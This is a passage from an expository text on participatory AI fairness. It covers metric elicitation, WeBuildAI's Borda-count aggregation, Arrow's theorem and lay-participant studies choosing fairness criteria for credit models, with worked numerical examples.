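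Token participation also remains a danger. The draft law would require an agency to seek decision subjects' views but not to follow them, which places the program on the consulting rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Representatives could advise against buying a system but couldn't stop the purchase. Lenhart, who warns against participation without real influence, wants any pilot to evaluate how representatives affected the final decisions. Agencies could make this evaluation easier by publishing the advice they received and their reasons for following or rejecting it.

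## Inferring standards from people's choices and combining them

A welfare claimant on a panel about a fraud detector may be sure that a false accusation is worse than a missed fraud. She probably can't say how many times worse, or how many extra false accusations she would accept to make two groups' rates equal. But she may be able to say fairly easily which of two detectors she prefers. In indirect elicitation, people make choices like this between systems or outcomes, and an algorithm works out which standard best explains their answers. If several people take part, someone also has to combine their standards into one.

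### Learning a metric from comparisons

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, developed a method of this kind for group fairness. They assume that a person assigns each system a cost and prefers the system with the lower cost. For yes-or-no decisions about two groups, the cost has the form

cost = (1 − λ) × (a₁ × FNR + a₂ × FPR) + λ × (b₁ × |FNR_A − FNR_B| + b₂ × |FPR_A − FPR_B|)

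FNR and FPR without a letter are the error rates for everyone together. The weights a₁ and a₂ are how bad each kind of error is, and b₁ and b₂ are how bad a gap between the groups is for each kind. The trade-off λ runs from 0, for someone who cares only about errors, to 1, for someone who cares only about gaps. Because only the relative size of the weights matters, the method scales them so that a₁² + a₂² = 1 and b₁² + b₂² = 1. A person with λ = 1 and positive values of b₁ and b₂ judges systems only by how far they are from equalized odds. With three or more groups, every pair has its own b weights, so a person can consider a gap between some groups worse than the same gap between others.

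The absolute values make the weights hard to infer, since a gap costs the same whichever group does worse. Hiranandani and colleagues get around this by choosing the questions carefully, in three stages:

1. Every system on offer treats both groups alike. The gaps are zero, so the choices depend only on a₁ and a₂.
2. Every system treats group B in the same crude way, for example by flagging everyone in it, and only group A's error rates vary. This fixes the direction of each gap. After a second round with a system that flags nobody in B, the algorithm can remove the effect of the a weights and solve for b₁ and b₂.
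3. Group B gets the error rates of random guessing, and group A gets rates at least as high. Only λ is still unknown.

At each stage the algorithm runs a binary search. It asks about the middle of the range in which a weight could lie and discards the half that the answers rule out.

### Four answers from one claimant

A simplified case shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the claimant cares only about false accusations, so that her cost is (1 − λ) × FPR + λ × (gap in FPR). The two groups contain equal numbers of honest people. The current detector wrongly flags 8% of them in group A and 2% in group B, or 5% overall with a gap of 6 points. An alternative would wrongly flag x% in both groups. She is indifferent between the two if

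(1 − λ) × 5 + λ × 6 = (1 − λ) × x, so that λ = (x − 5) / (x + 1)

The algorithm varies x and records which detector she picks.

| Equal detector's false positive rate | Her choice | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 11% in both groups | current detector | λ is below 0.5 |
| 7% in both groups | equal detector | λ is above 0.25 |
| 8.6% in both groups | current detector | λ is below 0.375 |
| 7.7% in both groups | equal detector | λ is above 0.31 |

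Four answers have narrowed λ from anywhere between 0 and 1 to a range about 0.06 wide, and six more would narrow it to about 0.001.

However, a value for λ can have implications she never considered. If the detector wrongly flagged one more percentage point of honest people in B and nothing changed in A, the overall rate would rise by half a point and the gap would shrink by a full point. Under the formula, this is an improvement whenever λ is above 1/3. Her answers so far allow values on both sides of 1/3. The panel therefore can't tell whether a city would score better under her metric for accusing more innocent people in B without helping anyone in A, and it would be better to ask her.

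The full procedure needs many more questions because it has more weights to find and uses four comparisons each time it halves a range. Based on the formulas Hiranandani and colleagues give for their implementation, finding every weight to a tolerance of 0.001 takes about 550 comparisons for yes-or-no decisions about two groups, about 3,600 for five groups, and about 68,000 for five groups and five possible outcomes. The number grows in proportion to the number of pairs of groups and, roughly, to the number of ways of mistaking one outcome for another. Assuming that a gap is equally bad for every pair of groups reduces the 3,600 to about 550.

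Hiranandani and colleagues used simulated respondents rather than people to answer these questions, generating 100 random cost functions for each combination of two to five groups and two to five outcomes. The method recovered the weights closely, and when it ranked 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets, its rankings almost exactly matched those of the simulated respondents. But every simulated respondent's standard had exactly the form the method assumes.

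### Ten people and a cancer test

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) built the first version of metric elicitation that real people could use. It left out group fairness and estimated a single weight, the importance of catching cancers relative to avoiding false alarms. Ten participants compared pairs of diagnostic systems, shown as flow charts and bar charts of results for 100 patients. After the search reached a weight, each participant compared another 15 pairs, chosen at random, without knowing that these were a test.

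The inferred metric agreed with at least 87% of the later choices for nine of the ten, and with 73% for the tenth. Ali and colleagues caution that they had no simpler method to compare with, so it is unclear how good these figures are. Many random pairs may be easy, since anyone who thinks a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm will answer them the same way.

The inferred weights varied widely. Six participants treated one missed cancer as being as bad as six or seven false alarms, two put the figure at about 2, and two put it at 31. All ten were highly educated and between 25 and 28 years old, so a cross-section of patients might disagree even more. In interviews afterwards, every participant knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse, which supports the premise behind inferring weights from choices. Participants also struggled with some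 of the practice questions about the charts, and they asked for true positive rates and a description of each mistake's consequences for a patient.

### Which metric matches lay judgments

Another approach is to find which of a few known metrics best predicts a person's choices. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, did this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They recruited 100 participants for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed the race, sex and true outcome of ten imaginary people, along with predictions from two algorithms with equal overall accuracy. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained why.

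Srivastava and colleagues needed no more than 20 questions to identify someone's metric, because a program chose each question based on the earlier answers. Choosing at random from the 9,262 possible questions would have taken at least 600. The program gave each of four metrics a 25% chance at the start and updated the chances after every answer. For example, if an answer were three times as likely from a supporter of demographic parity as from a supporter of any other metric, the chance of demographic parity would rise from 25% to 50%. A participant counted as matched to a metric once its chance passed 80%.

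| Metric matched | Crime prediction | Skin cancer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| None | 14% | 24% |

The result surprised Srivastava and colleagues, who had registered predictions that most people would favor equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine. Support for demographic parity in the crime scenario hardly varied with sex, age, education or politics, although the sample was younger and far more liberal than the US population.

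Demographic parity is also the easiest of the four metrics to apply by eye. A participant can count how many people in each group received a bad prediction and ignore the true outcomes. One participant, for example, complained only about an algorithm's predictions, saying that it predicted only Black women would reoffend. To check whether this ease affected the results, Srivastava and colleagues gave 20 people a version that calculated all four metrics for them. Demographic parity still matched 17 of the 20 for crime, but only 9 of the 20 for cancer. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that convenience explains part of the medical result. When the researchers replaced demographic parity with two other metrics, about half of the participants matched none of the metrics.

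The wording matters too, since "discriminatory" may bring to mind unequal treatment, while asking which algorithm a hospital should use might draw attention to missed cancers. In a separate survey, participants chose among three algorithms that ranged from 94% accuracy, with a 10-point gap between men and women, to 86% accuracy for both. Their standards seemed to depend on the stakes, as they put more weight on accuracy for skin cancer than for flu, and more for jail time than for bail. In an experiment on loans, Saxena and colleagues instead offered three definitions of individual fairness and found most support for one that resembles calibration.

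A later paper, *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020), questions what such a match would prove. It argues that researchers who look for the metric closest to lay opinion call their work descriptive but tacitly assume that people judge fairness well. If 80% of participants favor demographic parity because they overlooked the true outcomes, a court has little reason to adopt that metric. The objection has less force when the participants are the people the errors will affect, because they may have a right to influence the standard even if they judge no better than anyone else. The workers in this experiment, however, had no personal stake in either scenario.

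### What the inference takes for granted

Inferring standards from people's choices works only if they would make the same choices on another day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out that surveys of moral judgments usually question each participant once. It describes a test that asked the same people, in ten sessions over two weeks, which of two patients should get a kidney. It warns that an AI tool trained on unstable answers could be misaligned with the people who gave them.

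A simple binary search is especially vulnerable to mistakes. If the claimant had answered the second question in the table carelessly, the search would have confined λ to values below 0.25, and no later answer could have moved it back above that. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are correct is only 66%. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that their method tolerates errors, but only where the two systems are nearly tied. Updating probabilities, as Srivastava and colleagues do, tolerates mistakes better because no single answer rules anything out.

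The method also works only if the person's standard belongs to the family of metrics being considered. The cost formula above is built from error rates, so it can't express demographic parity or predictive parity, which also depend on base rates. Someone who supports demographic parity, as most participants in the 2019 experiment did, would still be assigned a set of weights, but those weights wouldn't describe their standard. The formula also can't express individual fairness or a rule such as "never make one group worse off merely to close a gap". Checking the inferred metric against new choices, as Ali and colleagues did, can show that it fits poorly but not what it leaves out.

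People must also understand the questions. Questions that suit the algorithm can seem strange to a person, who might have to choose between two fraud detectors that both accuse every honest claimant in group B. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that an internet service could instead give users two versions and see which one they engage with more. This avoids confusing questions, but people may use a version more for reasons unrelated to fairness.

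They also say that a metric learned in one setting can be used in another if the expert believes the context and trade-offs are the same. An inferred standard is therefore as context-specific as the questions used to infer it. The mathematics does not show when two settings are similar enough, so a person has to decide.

### WeBuildAI

The best-known attempt to build a working system from several people's inferred standards took place at 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. When a shop has food it can't sell, the organization finds a charity to take it and a volunteer to drive it there. Employees chose the charities by hand and tended to remember the ones they had used recently, which is partly why 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers time but favors wealthier areas, where there are more donors.

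In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year designing an algorithm for these choices with the people involved. They recruited 23 participants: 3 employees, 8 people from charities that receive food, 6 volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and 6 donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions.

Participants first compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary charities that differed in travel time, poverty, income, access to food, size and recent donations. The researchers used these answers to fit a separate model for each participant, which scores a charity by a weighted sum of its features. An earlier paper, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), had reported that such models were about 90% accurate in the food project for people who answered as many as 100 questions. The final models were 56% to 94% accurate on 50 new comparisons.

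Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who compared the two kinds of model, 10 preferred the one inferred from their choices and 5 preferred the one they had written. One participant kept his own rules even though they predicted his answers less well than the inferred model did (76% against 90%). He thought policy should come from principles rather than from case-by-case reactions.

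The two methods sometimes produced different standards for the same person. One employee's written rules favored poor areas, but her choices between pairs favored short journeys because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She kept the model based on her choices. Another participant had favored large charities in some comparisons and small ones in others, then decided while writing her rules that size shouldn't matter. Both women formed their standards partly by using the tools, which is a reason to let people see and revise an inferred standard before anyone applies it.

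Lee and colleagues combined the models using the Borda count. Each model ranks all the charities that could take a donation. With m charities, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place none. The charities with the most points head the final list, and a dispatcher chooses from the top twelve. Under the Borda count, moving an option up in someone's ranking never lowers its final position. If two separate groups of voters would each pick the same winner, the combined group would pick it too.

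The procedure weighted votes by role, as all but one of the participants wanted. The shares they suggested averaged 46% for the nonprofit's employees, 24% for charities, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Because there were only three employees, each employee's model counted about five times as much as a charity's. The people who eat the food had the most at stake, but they had no votes and no say in the weights. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know how the food reaches them and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them, so charity staff spoke on their behalf.

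Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations to the half of charities that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = all charities get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where donations went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

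The algorithm would have spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without longer journeys. It is less clear how much of this came from participation. Choosing charities at random gave a still lower Gini index of 32, so evenness alone is easy to achieve. Lee and colleagues did not compare the result with that of an algorithm designed only by experts, which might have done just as well. The figures come from a simulation in which no volunteer could turn down a drive.

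The effects on participants are easier to trace to the process. Many trusted the organization more afterwards, but one volunteer trusted it less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access. An employee who had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short journeys learned from their models that many did not.

### Three metrics in a circle

The same methods could combine people's rankings of fairness metrics. Suppose three equally large groups must choose a metric for the hiring software. Campaigners for a disadvantaged group distrust the records of who is qualified, so they want equal selection rates (demographic parity). Qualified applicants want an equal chance of being noticed and fear that equal selection rates would leave some of them out. Employers care most that the people they select are good. Their second choice is demographic parity, because they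 can check it without data on who is truly qualified.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners | demographic parity | equalized odds | predictive parity |
| Qualified applicants | equalized odds | predictive parity | demographic parity |
| Employers | predictive parity | demographic parity | equalized odds |

Campaigners and employers prefer demographic parity to equalized odds, so demographic parity wins that vote by two groups to one. Equalized odds beats predictive parity by the same margin, but predictive parity beats demographic parity. Whichever metric they adopt, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative.

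A chair who puts the metrics to two successive votes can therefore decide the outcome by choosing the order, because the metric that enters last wins. For example, if the groups first choose between demographic parity and equalized odds, and the winner then faces predictive parity, predictive parity wins.

The Borda count gives each metric three points here, a tie. Suppose instead that there are 40 campaigners, 35 applicants and 25 employers. The majorities still form a circle, but equalized odds wins the Borda count with 110 points, against 105 for demographic parity and 85 for predictive parity. If someone removes predictive parity, which came last, from the ballot, demographic parity beats equalized odds by 65 to 35. The winner changes even though nobody has changed their mind about those two metrics. Whoever writes the list of metrics therefore has some power over the result, even by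 adding one that can't win.

Voters can also gain by lying. If the 25 employers pretend to rank demographic parity first and predictive parity second, demographic parity wins with 130 points, and the employers avoid their least favorite metric. Lee and colleagues consider such lying unlikely in their system, because each model votes on a long series of unpredictable donations. A city that chooses one metric in one vote would lack that protection.

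### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever rule can remove all of these problems. He considered methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and asked for four things:

- The method works for any rankings that people might have.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
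- No single person's ranking always prevails.

No method has all four properties. Majority voting on each pair can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, but it lacks the third property, as the change in the winner showed.

A city can still make a meaningful collective choice of metric. Under Arrow's theorem, a method must fail for some set of rankings, but not necessarily for the city's own. If one metric beats every other in a majority vote, the city can adopt it. The theorem doesn't justify leaving the decision to experts, since three experts who disagree can produce the same circle. Appointing a single expert avoids the circle only by giving up the last condition.

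Circles also can't arise for some kinds of question. Suppose the groups have agreed on a metric and must choose a tolerance. One wants 1 percentage point, another 3 and the third 6, and each prefers a tolerance nearer its ideal to one farther away in the same direction. A tolerance of 3 then beats every alternative, because two of the three groups oppose any increase and two oppose any decrease. With an odd number of voters whose preferences follow this pattern, the middle voter's choice always wins. Voting on tolerances is therefore safer than voting on metrics, provided that opinions line up along a scale.

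### Combining numbers instead of rankings

Arrow's conditions concern rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone feels. Metric elicitation produces numbers, which people can average, but the average may depend on whether the numbers are expressed as weights or ratios. In the cancer study, the average of the ten weights treats a missed cancer as 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Averaging the participants' ratios gives 10.6, because the two people whose ratio was 31 then have a much larger effect. The median is about 6.5 either way, which is a reason to prefer it when there is only one weight to set.

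Other methods combine people's interests separately for each decision. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, give every stakeholder a reward between 0 and 1 for each possible action and outcome. A model predicts the likely outcomes, the system calculates each stakeholder's expected reward, and a compromise rule selects an action. In one of their tests, a bank, an applicant and a regulator have interests in whether to grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse. An invented case shows how much the choice of compromise rule can affect the decision.

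| | Bank | Applicant | Regulator | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the loan | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Grant a smaller loan | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Refuse | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.018 |

Maximizing the sum of the bank's and the applicant's numbers leads to granting the loan. The maximin rule, which maximizes the lower of the two numbers, leads to a smaller loan, as does the Nash bargaining solution, which here maximizes their product. The sum and the maximin rule make sense only if 0.5 for the bank means as much as 0.5 for the applicant. The product doesn't need that assumption, since doubling all of the bank's numbers would double every product and leave the choice unchanged.

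Vineis and colleagues' system chooses a rule by trying several on past data, scoring each on measures such as accuracy, profit and demographic parity, and keeping the one with the highest weighted score. On real loan data, systems that served a single goal tended to predict better than the compromises but did worse on demographic parity. However, whoever sets the weights decides much of what the compromise was supposed to settle. Vineis and colleagues also wrote the stakeholders' rewards themselves, with some random variation, and assumed that nobody would misstate their preferences. Their experiments therefore test the method of compromise without any applicants or banks taking part.

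Researchers can also infer the compromise rule itself from past decisions. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) explores this in simulations that use the models of 18 WeBuildAI stakeholders. A city could use such a method to find out whose interests its past decisions had favored, before it asks a panel whether to continue.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar approach for AI systems made of models from different contributors. Each model could rank the options in a decision, and the Borda count could merge the rankings. The researchers did not try this and ran the systems themselves. They add that votes could reflect how much each person had contributed. A loan applicant who contributed no model would then have no vote on the rule used to decide her loan.

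## Asking people to choose, write and negotiate criteria

Researchers can also ask people for their standards directly, instead of inferring them from choices between systems. They explain the metrics, let each person pick one or write a new one, and ask how large a gap that person would accept. Participants then know what they are choosing and can give reasons for it. They can also try to persuade one another, which they can't do when an algorithm merges their votes.

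### Eighteen people and eight metrics

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 people without a background in AI to judge a model that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. The model was trained on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 applicants by 20 features, and it correctly classified 76% of the 200 applicants in the test set.

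Each participant spent an hour with software that explained eight metrics in words, charts and individual cases, then ranked three favorites and set tolerances. Two of the eight are new here. *Conditional statistical parity* is demographic parity among people who share a legitimate feature L, such as the same kind of job:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = B)

Women and men in skilled jobs must get good ratings equally often, but skilled workers may get them more often than unskilled workers. *Consistency*, a version of individual fairness, measures how many of the five applicants most similar to each person got the same prediction as that person.

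| Metric | First choices |
|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 |
| Consistency | 5 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 |
| Equalized odds | 1 |
| Demographic parity, predictive parity, equal false positive rates | 0 |

The total is 20 because two participants ranked two metrics joint first. Supporters of conditional statistical parity mostly thought a bank should compare similar people. One said grouping managers with people in other jobs would itself discriminate. Another objected that age affects employment and credit history, so dividing people by those features isn't fair to the young. The largest gap participants would accept between two groups ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points, and 14 of the 18 chose 10 or less.

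### Three teams that had to agree

Luo and colleagues then put people with similar preferences into different teams, so that every team would have something to negotiate. Each team had an hour to agree unanimously on a metric. The researchers had a Borda count as a fallback but never needed it.

The first team narrowed its options by vote to conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness, then split three to three. One supporter of counterfactual fairness objected that a group metric could give the loan to only one of two people with the same finances because of that person's group. Someone on the other side said that choosing individual fairness would be selfish. The team agreed to use conditional statistical parity to test the model and counterfactual fairness to reconsider the case of anyone who complained.

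In the second team, everyone defended their favorites and nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the members insisted on unanimity. They finally agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first and then check individuals with counterfactual fairness and consistency. Two people did most of the talking in the third team's debate, and the team ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

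All three agreements contain the same two metrics, largely because each side kept its own. This postpones part of the conflict, because a bank would still have to decide what to do with a model that passes one metric and fails the other. It would also have no agreed tolerance, since the teams were asked to settle only the metric. The first team came closest to a workable rule because it used one metric in audits and the other in complaints.

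The order of priority may also have depended on who attended. One member of the third team, whose first choice was conditional statistical parity, missed the meeting. The five who came leaned three to two toward counterfactual fairness, so the full team would have started evenly split. A simple count of points from everyone's rankings would have given a different result. Conditional statistical parity would have won with 36 points, and consistency, which two of the three teams dropped, would have beaten counterfactual fairness by 23 to 21.

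### Choosing whom to protect

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) used the same data but also let participants decide which features the model should not discriminate on. In sessions of nearly two hours, each person chose and ranked features, paired each one with a metric and a tolerance, and could then change the ranking. Participants could also invent metrics. The researchers found six patterns in the 26 participants' answers.

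| Pattern | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Broad choice of features | They chose six features on average, and 19 of the 20 features came up at least once |
| Fine-grained metrics | They picked counterfactual fairness most often (31 of 128 pairings) and demographic parity never |
| Custom metrics | They made their own in 28 pairings, mostly by combining existing metrics |
| Different metrics for different features | 20 of the 26 used at least two metrics |
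| Strict tolerances | They set averages of 3.2% to 6% for the common pairings with existing metrics |
| Changing priorities | 10 of the 26 revised their ranking by the end |

Gender and foreign worker status each appeared on 21 lists and age on 20. But 15 people also chose whether an applicant has a registered telephone, and 12 chose the number of dependents. An expert who tested this dataset only for age, gender and foreign worker status, as is common, would have ignored both. Participants objected to the telephone mainly because they thought it irrelevant, and one called it "nonsense". That objection is partly factual, since a bank can check whether people with telephones repay more often, whereas the claim that a bank shouldn't judge people by their gender doesn't depend on any such check.

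The fourth pattern, using different metrics for different features, challenges context-specific standards as well as universal ones, because most of these people did not want a single metric even within one loan model. However, the result may depend on how many metrics researchers offer. Luo and colleagues note that people in an earlier study of child-welfare predictions, who could choose from only three group metrics, tended to use the same one for every feature.

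The four-fifths rule limits the ratio between two groups' rates, so the gap it allows depends on those rates. If a bank approves 70% of the better-off group, the rule allows a gap of 14 percentage points, but if an employer hires 20% of the better-off group, it allows only 4. The researchers describe this legal rule as allowing a deviation of 20%, which makes participants' tolerances look much stricter by comparison. The tolerances were stricter than the rule for a bank that approves most applicants, but could be looser than the rule in a competitive job market. Like the small clinic's 5-point tolerance, they would also be hard to check in small groups.

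### Writing criteria from scratch

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) first asked 18 people what fairness meant to them and then showed them cards explaining the same eight metrics. A researcher and a software prototype helped each person turn these ideas into criteria that a computer could test on the credit model, with the researcher sometimes writing the code on the spot. The participants produced 47 criteria, between one and five each.

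| Type of criterion | Criteria | People | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing metric | 15 | 8 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers |
| Combination of existing metrics | 8 | 6 | Changing an applicant's gender changes nothing, and women and men get good ratings equally often |
| New outcome metric | 6 | 5 | Among bad risks who want short loans, foreign and other workers get good ratings equally often |
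| Rule about procedure | 18 | 12 | The model may not use gender, foreign worker status or telephone |

The participant who wrote the first example, a 46-year-old manager in IT, wanted unskilled workers who are good risks to have the same chance of a good rating as everyone else who is a good risk:

P(Ŷ = good | Y = good, job = unskilled) = P(Ŷ = good | Y = good, job = other)

Of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric, 13 concerned features that the law does not protect, such as a person's job. But those 13 came from only six people, and participants may still have cared about gender, which came up in combinations of features and in rules about procedure.

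Three of the six new metrics limited the false negative rate (the share of good risks whom the model rates as bad) for all applicants together. These metrics protect qualified people but do not compare groups, so a model could satisfy them while making most of its mistakes about immigrants.

The largest category, procedure, concerned what goes into a decision. Ten of its 18 rules banned features from the model, and the other eight specified which features should count and how much. Luo and colleagues had excluded such views from the 26-person study. They recruited 30 people but left out four who judged fairness by whether the bank used the right information to assess ability to repay, and they dropped some answers from three others who wanted certain features excluded. This kept the analysis focused on outcomes, but it also removed an idea of fairness that proved common when researchers allowed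 for it.

The researchers' tools may have shaped the 47 criteria too. The prototype's four modules match the four rows of the table, and almost half of the criteria used metrics from the cards. The best evidence that participants thought independently is that some asked for things the tools did not offer. Nine people wanted to ban a feature from the model's training, which the prototype had no way to do, and three arrived at the false negative rate, which no card listed.

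Turning an idea into a number can also change the idea. The prototype scored procedural rules by the percentage a model followed. If someone wrote ten rules and set a tolerance of 15%, a model that broke one would pass, even if that rule banned using gender.

### Judging 13 government systems

*Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond credit to 13 scenarios, including immigration fraud detection, housing programs and forest fire prediction. The study recruited 110 people online, and each evaluated AI systems in up to three scenarios. Participants rated how risky a mistake would be from 1 to 5, named the groups it might harm and said which group designers should focus on to limit bias. They did not choose metrics.

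Jackson and colleagues conclude that the participants showed *principled subjectivity*, meaning each person applies stable values but adapts them to the case. Someone who cares about poverty, for instance, might look for harm to poor people in every system, yet consider a mistake about housing much worse than one about solar power. If lay people judge this way, an agency can learn from their answers even when they disagree.

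Participants rated some uses of AI as riskier than others, with average ratings ranging from 3.1 for managing renewable energy to 4.3 for detecting immigration fraud. About 37% of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between people. In 81.5% of cases, participants named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, but on average they named only about half of those groups.

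But stable differences need not come from principles, since some people tick higher numbers than others. The researchers measured participants' values with a standard questionnaire, and none of the five they tested, which included benevolence and power, predicted the ratings. Context also had a modest effect, with the expected rating only about 0.6 points higher for the most severe scenario, as coded by the researchers, than for the least severe. Participants gave tools that evaluate teaching materials an average of 4.0, one of the highest ratings, although the researchers had put these tools in the lowest category of severity. The study provides stronger evidence that lay people judge consistently and notice context than that values guide their judgments.

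Their general opinions were less consistent. Ninety percent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being to be fair, but 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider people's needs. At least 39% must have agreed with both. Jackson and colleagues suggest that "main goals" may have been unclear. A city that asked only one of these questions could easily misjudge its residents' views.

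The instructions may also have influenced the answers. Before they began, participants watched a video about biased AI, and anyone who failed the questions about the video could not take part. They also met Eric, a fictional social worker concerned with housing insecurity and barriers to employment, and saw his answers to the same questions about a hiring system. The researchers acknowledge that Eric's example may have drawn participants' attention to social equity. This makes it hard to interpret another finding, that 79% of participants wanted algorithms to take people's backgrounds into account to address past inequality.

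### What participants understood

People can choose a metric meaningfully only if they understand it. The 18 people who wrote their own criteria averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a multiple-choice test afterwards. In contrast, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 70 people, half of them job seekers and half human resources employees, an online dashboard that explained four metrics. Their median test score was 39.6% before they used the dashboard and 43.2% afterwards.

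Differences between the tests probably explain part of the gap. Verheyden and colleagues used mostly open questions because people can guess or recognize the right answer on a multiple-choice test. Many of their questions concerned the dashboard's own combined score, and their participants had no researcher in the room to ask. Most still identified the group that the system disadvantaged most, so people can notice a disparity without understanding the metric behind it. That may be enough for them to raise an alarm, but not to choose between equalized odds and predictive parity. Researchers also can't rely on people to say when they are confused, because participants' sense of how well they understood matched their previous familiarity with the subject more closely than their actual understanding.

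An explanation can also change what a metric means. In all three credit studies, the software tested counterfactual fairness by switching one feature, such as gender, and leaving the rest of the applicant's record unchanged. The original definition also requires changing everything that the feature influences. The red-car insurer described by Kusner and colleagues would therefore fail the original test but pass the simplified one, because switching a customer's race leaves the car red. Any model that never sees gender passes the simplified test for gender. Some participants liked counterfactual fairness because it seemed easy to verify.

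Which options people see, and how those options are presented, may matter as much as the explanation. Demographic parity matched most participants' judgments in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, but nobody put it first when Luo and colleagues explained it alongside seven alternatives. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018), Saxena, Huang and colleagues also asked about loans, but their participants favored a version of calibration, which was not among those eight metrics. The participants and scenarios differed too, so it is unclear how much of the contrast is due to presentation. Still, a preference found in one of these studies may not hold in another.

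### Small samples and old loans

All three credit studies come from overlapping teams, used the same dataset and recruited partly through a university. Of the 30 people recruited for the 26-person study, 29 had a degree. The samples are also too small to measure public opinion. Even if the 18 people in the EARN study had been a random sample, first-choice support of 7 out of 18 would be compatible with support from about 17% to 64% of the population. These studies are more useful for discovering what people might want than for estimating how many want it, because a single participant can show that a checklist of protected features leaves something out.

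The dataset is old enough to list savings in Deutsche Marks, and a modern lender may not record whether someone has a telephone. Credit is also unusual because most people have a clear idea of what should count, the ability to repay, and can dismiss the rest as irrelevant. In medicine, age and sex often help diagnose a disease, so patients would probably be slower to ask a hospital to ignore them.

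Participants could imagine needing a loan, but none depended on this model for one. In the 26-person study, the researchers deliberately did not tell people how the model would rate them, because people tend to consider a system fairer when it favors them. This encouraged impartiality but left out the experience of someone the model had refused. A few participants described similar experiences from their own lives. One of the 18 people who wrote criteria said a lender had once rejected her because she was an immigrant.

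*Altering Power Relations in Defining AI Fairness* (Gibin, 2025) describes a wider effort by the European MAMMOth project, which held six workshops with groups that AI systems often discriminate against, collected 171 survey responses and interviewed 29 experts. The participants approached fairness differently but agreed on some points. Consulting this many people for every use of a model would be expensive.

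### When removing gender hurts women

Half of the 18 people who wrote criteria wanted the bank to exclude certain features from its model. Like a ban on using race, this would leave correlated features in the model and could hurt the people it was meant to protect.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and the bank lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Only 16 of the 30 men with short work records would repay. Many of the women with short records took time off to raise children, and 40 of the 45 would repay. Among people with long records, 50 of 55 women and 64 of 70 men would repay.

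| What the model sees | Creditworthy women who get a loan | Creditworthy men who get a loan | Loans that default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work record only | 50 of 90 (56%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 11 |
| Work record and gender | 90 of 90 (100%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 |
| Neither | 90 of 90 (100%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | 30 |

A model that uses only work records rejects all applicants with short records, because 75% of them, men and women combined, would repay. It complies with the ban on using gender and passes the simplified test of counterfactual fairness, but creditworthy women are much less likely than creditworthy men to get a loan. If the model also uses gender, it approves the women with short records. No man loses a loan, but the gap now favors women. If the bank removes both gender and work records, the model can use only the overall repayment rate of 85%, so it approves everyone. The gap disappears,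 but the number of defaults nearly triples.

The woman who combined two metrics in her criterion wanted a person's rating to stay the same if their gender were changed, and women and men to get good ratings equally often. Only the last model meets both conditions. She can't decide whether to accept the extra defaults until someone shows her the table.

### When to correct a criterion and when to defer to it

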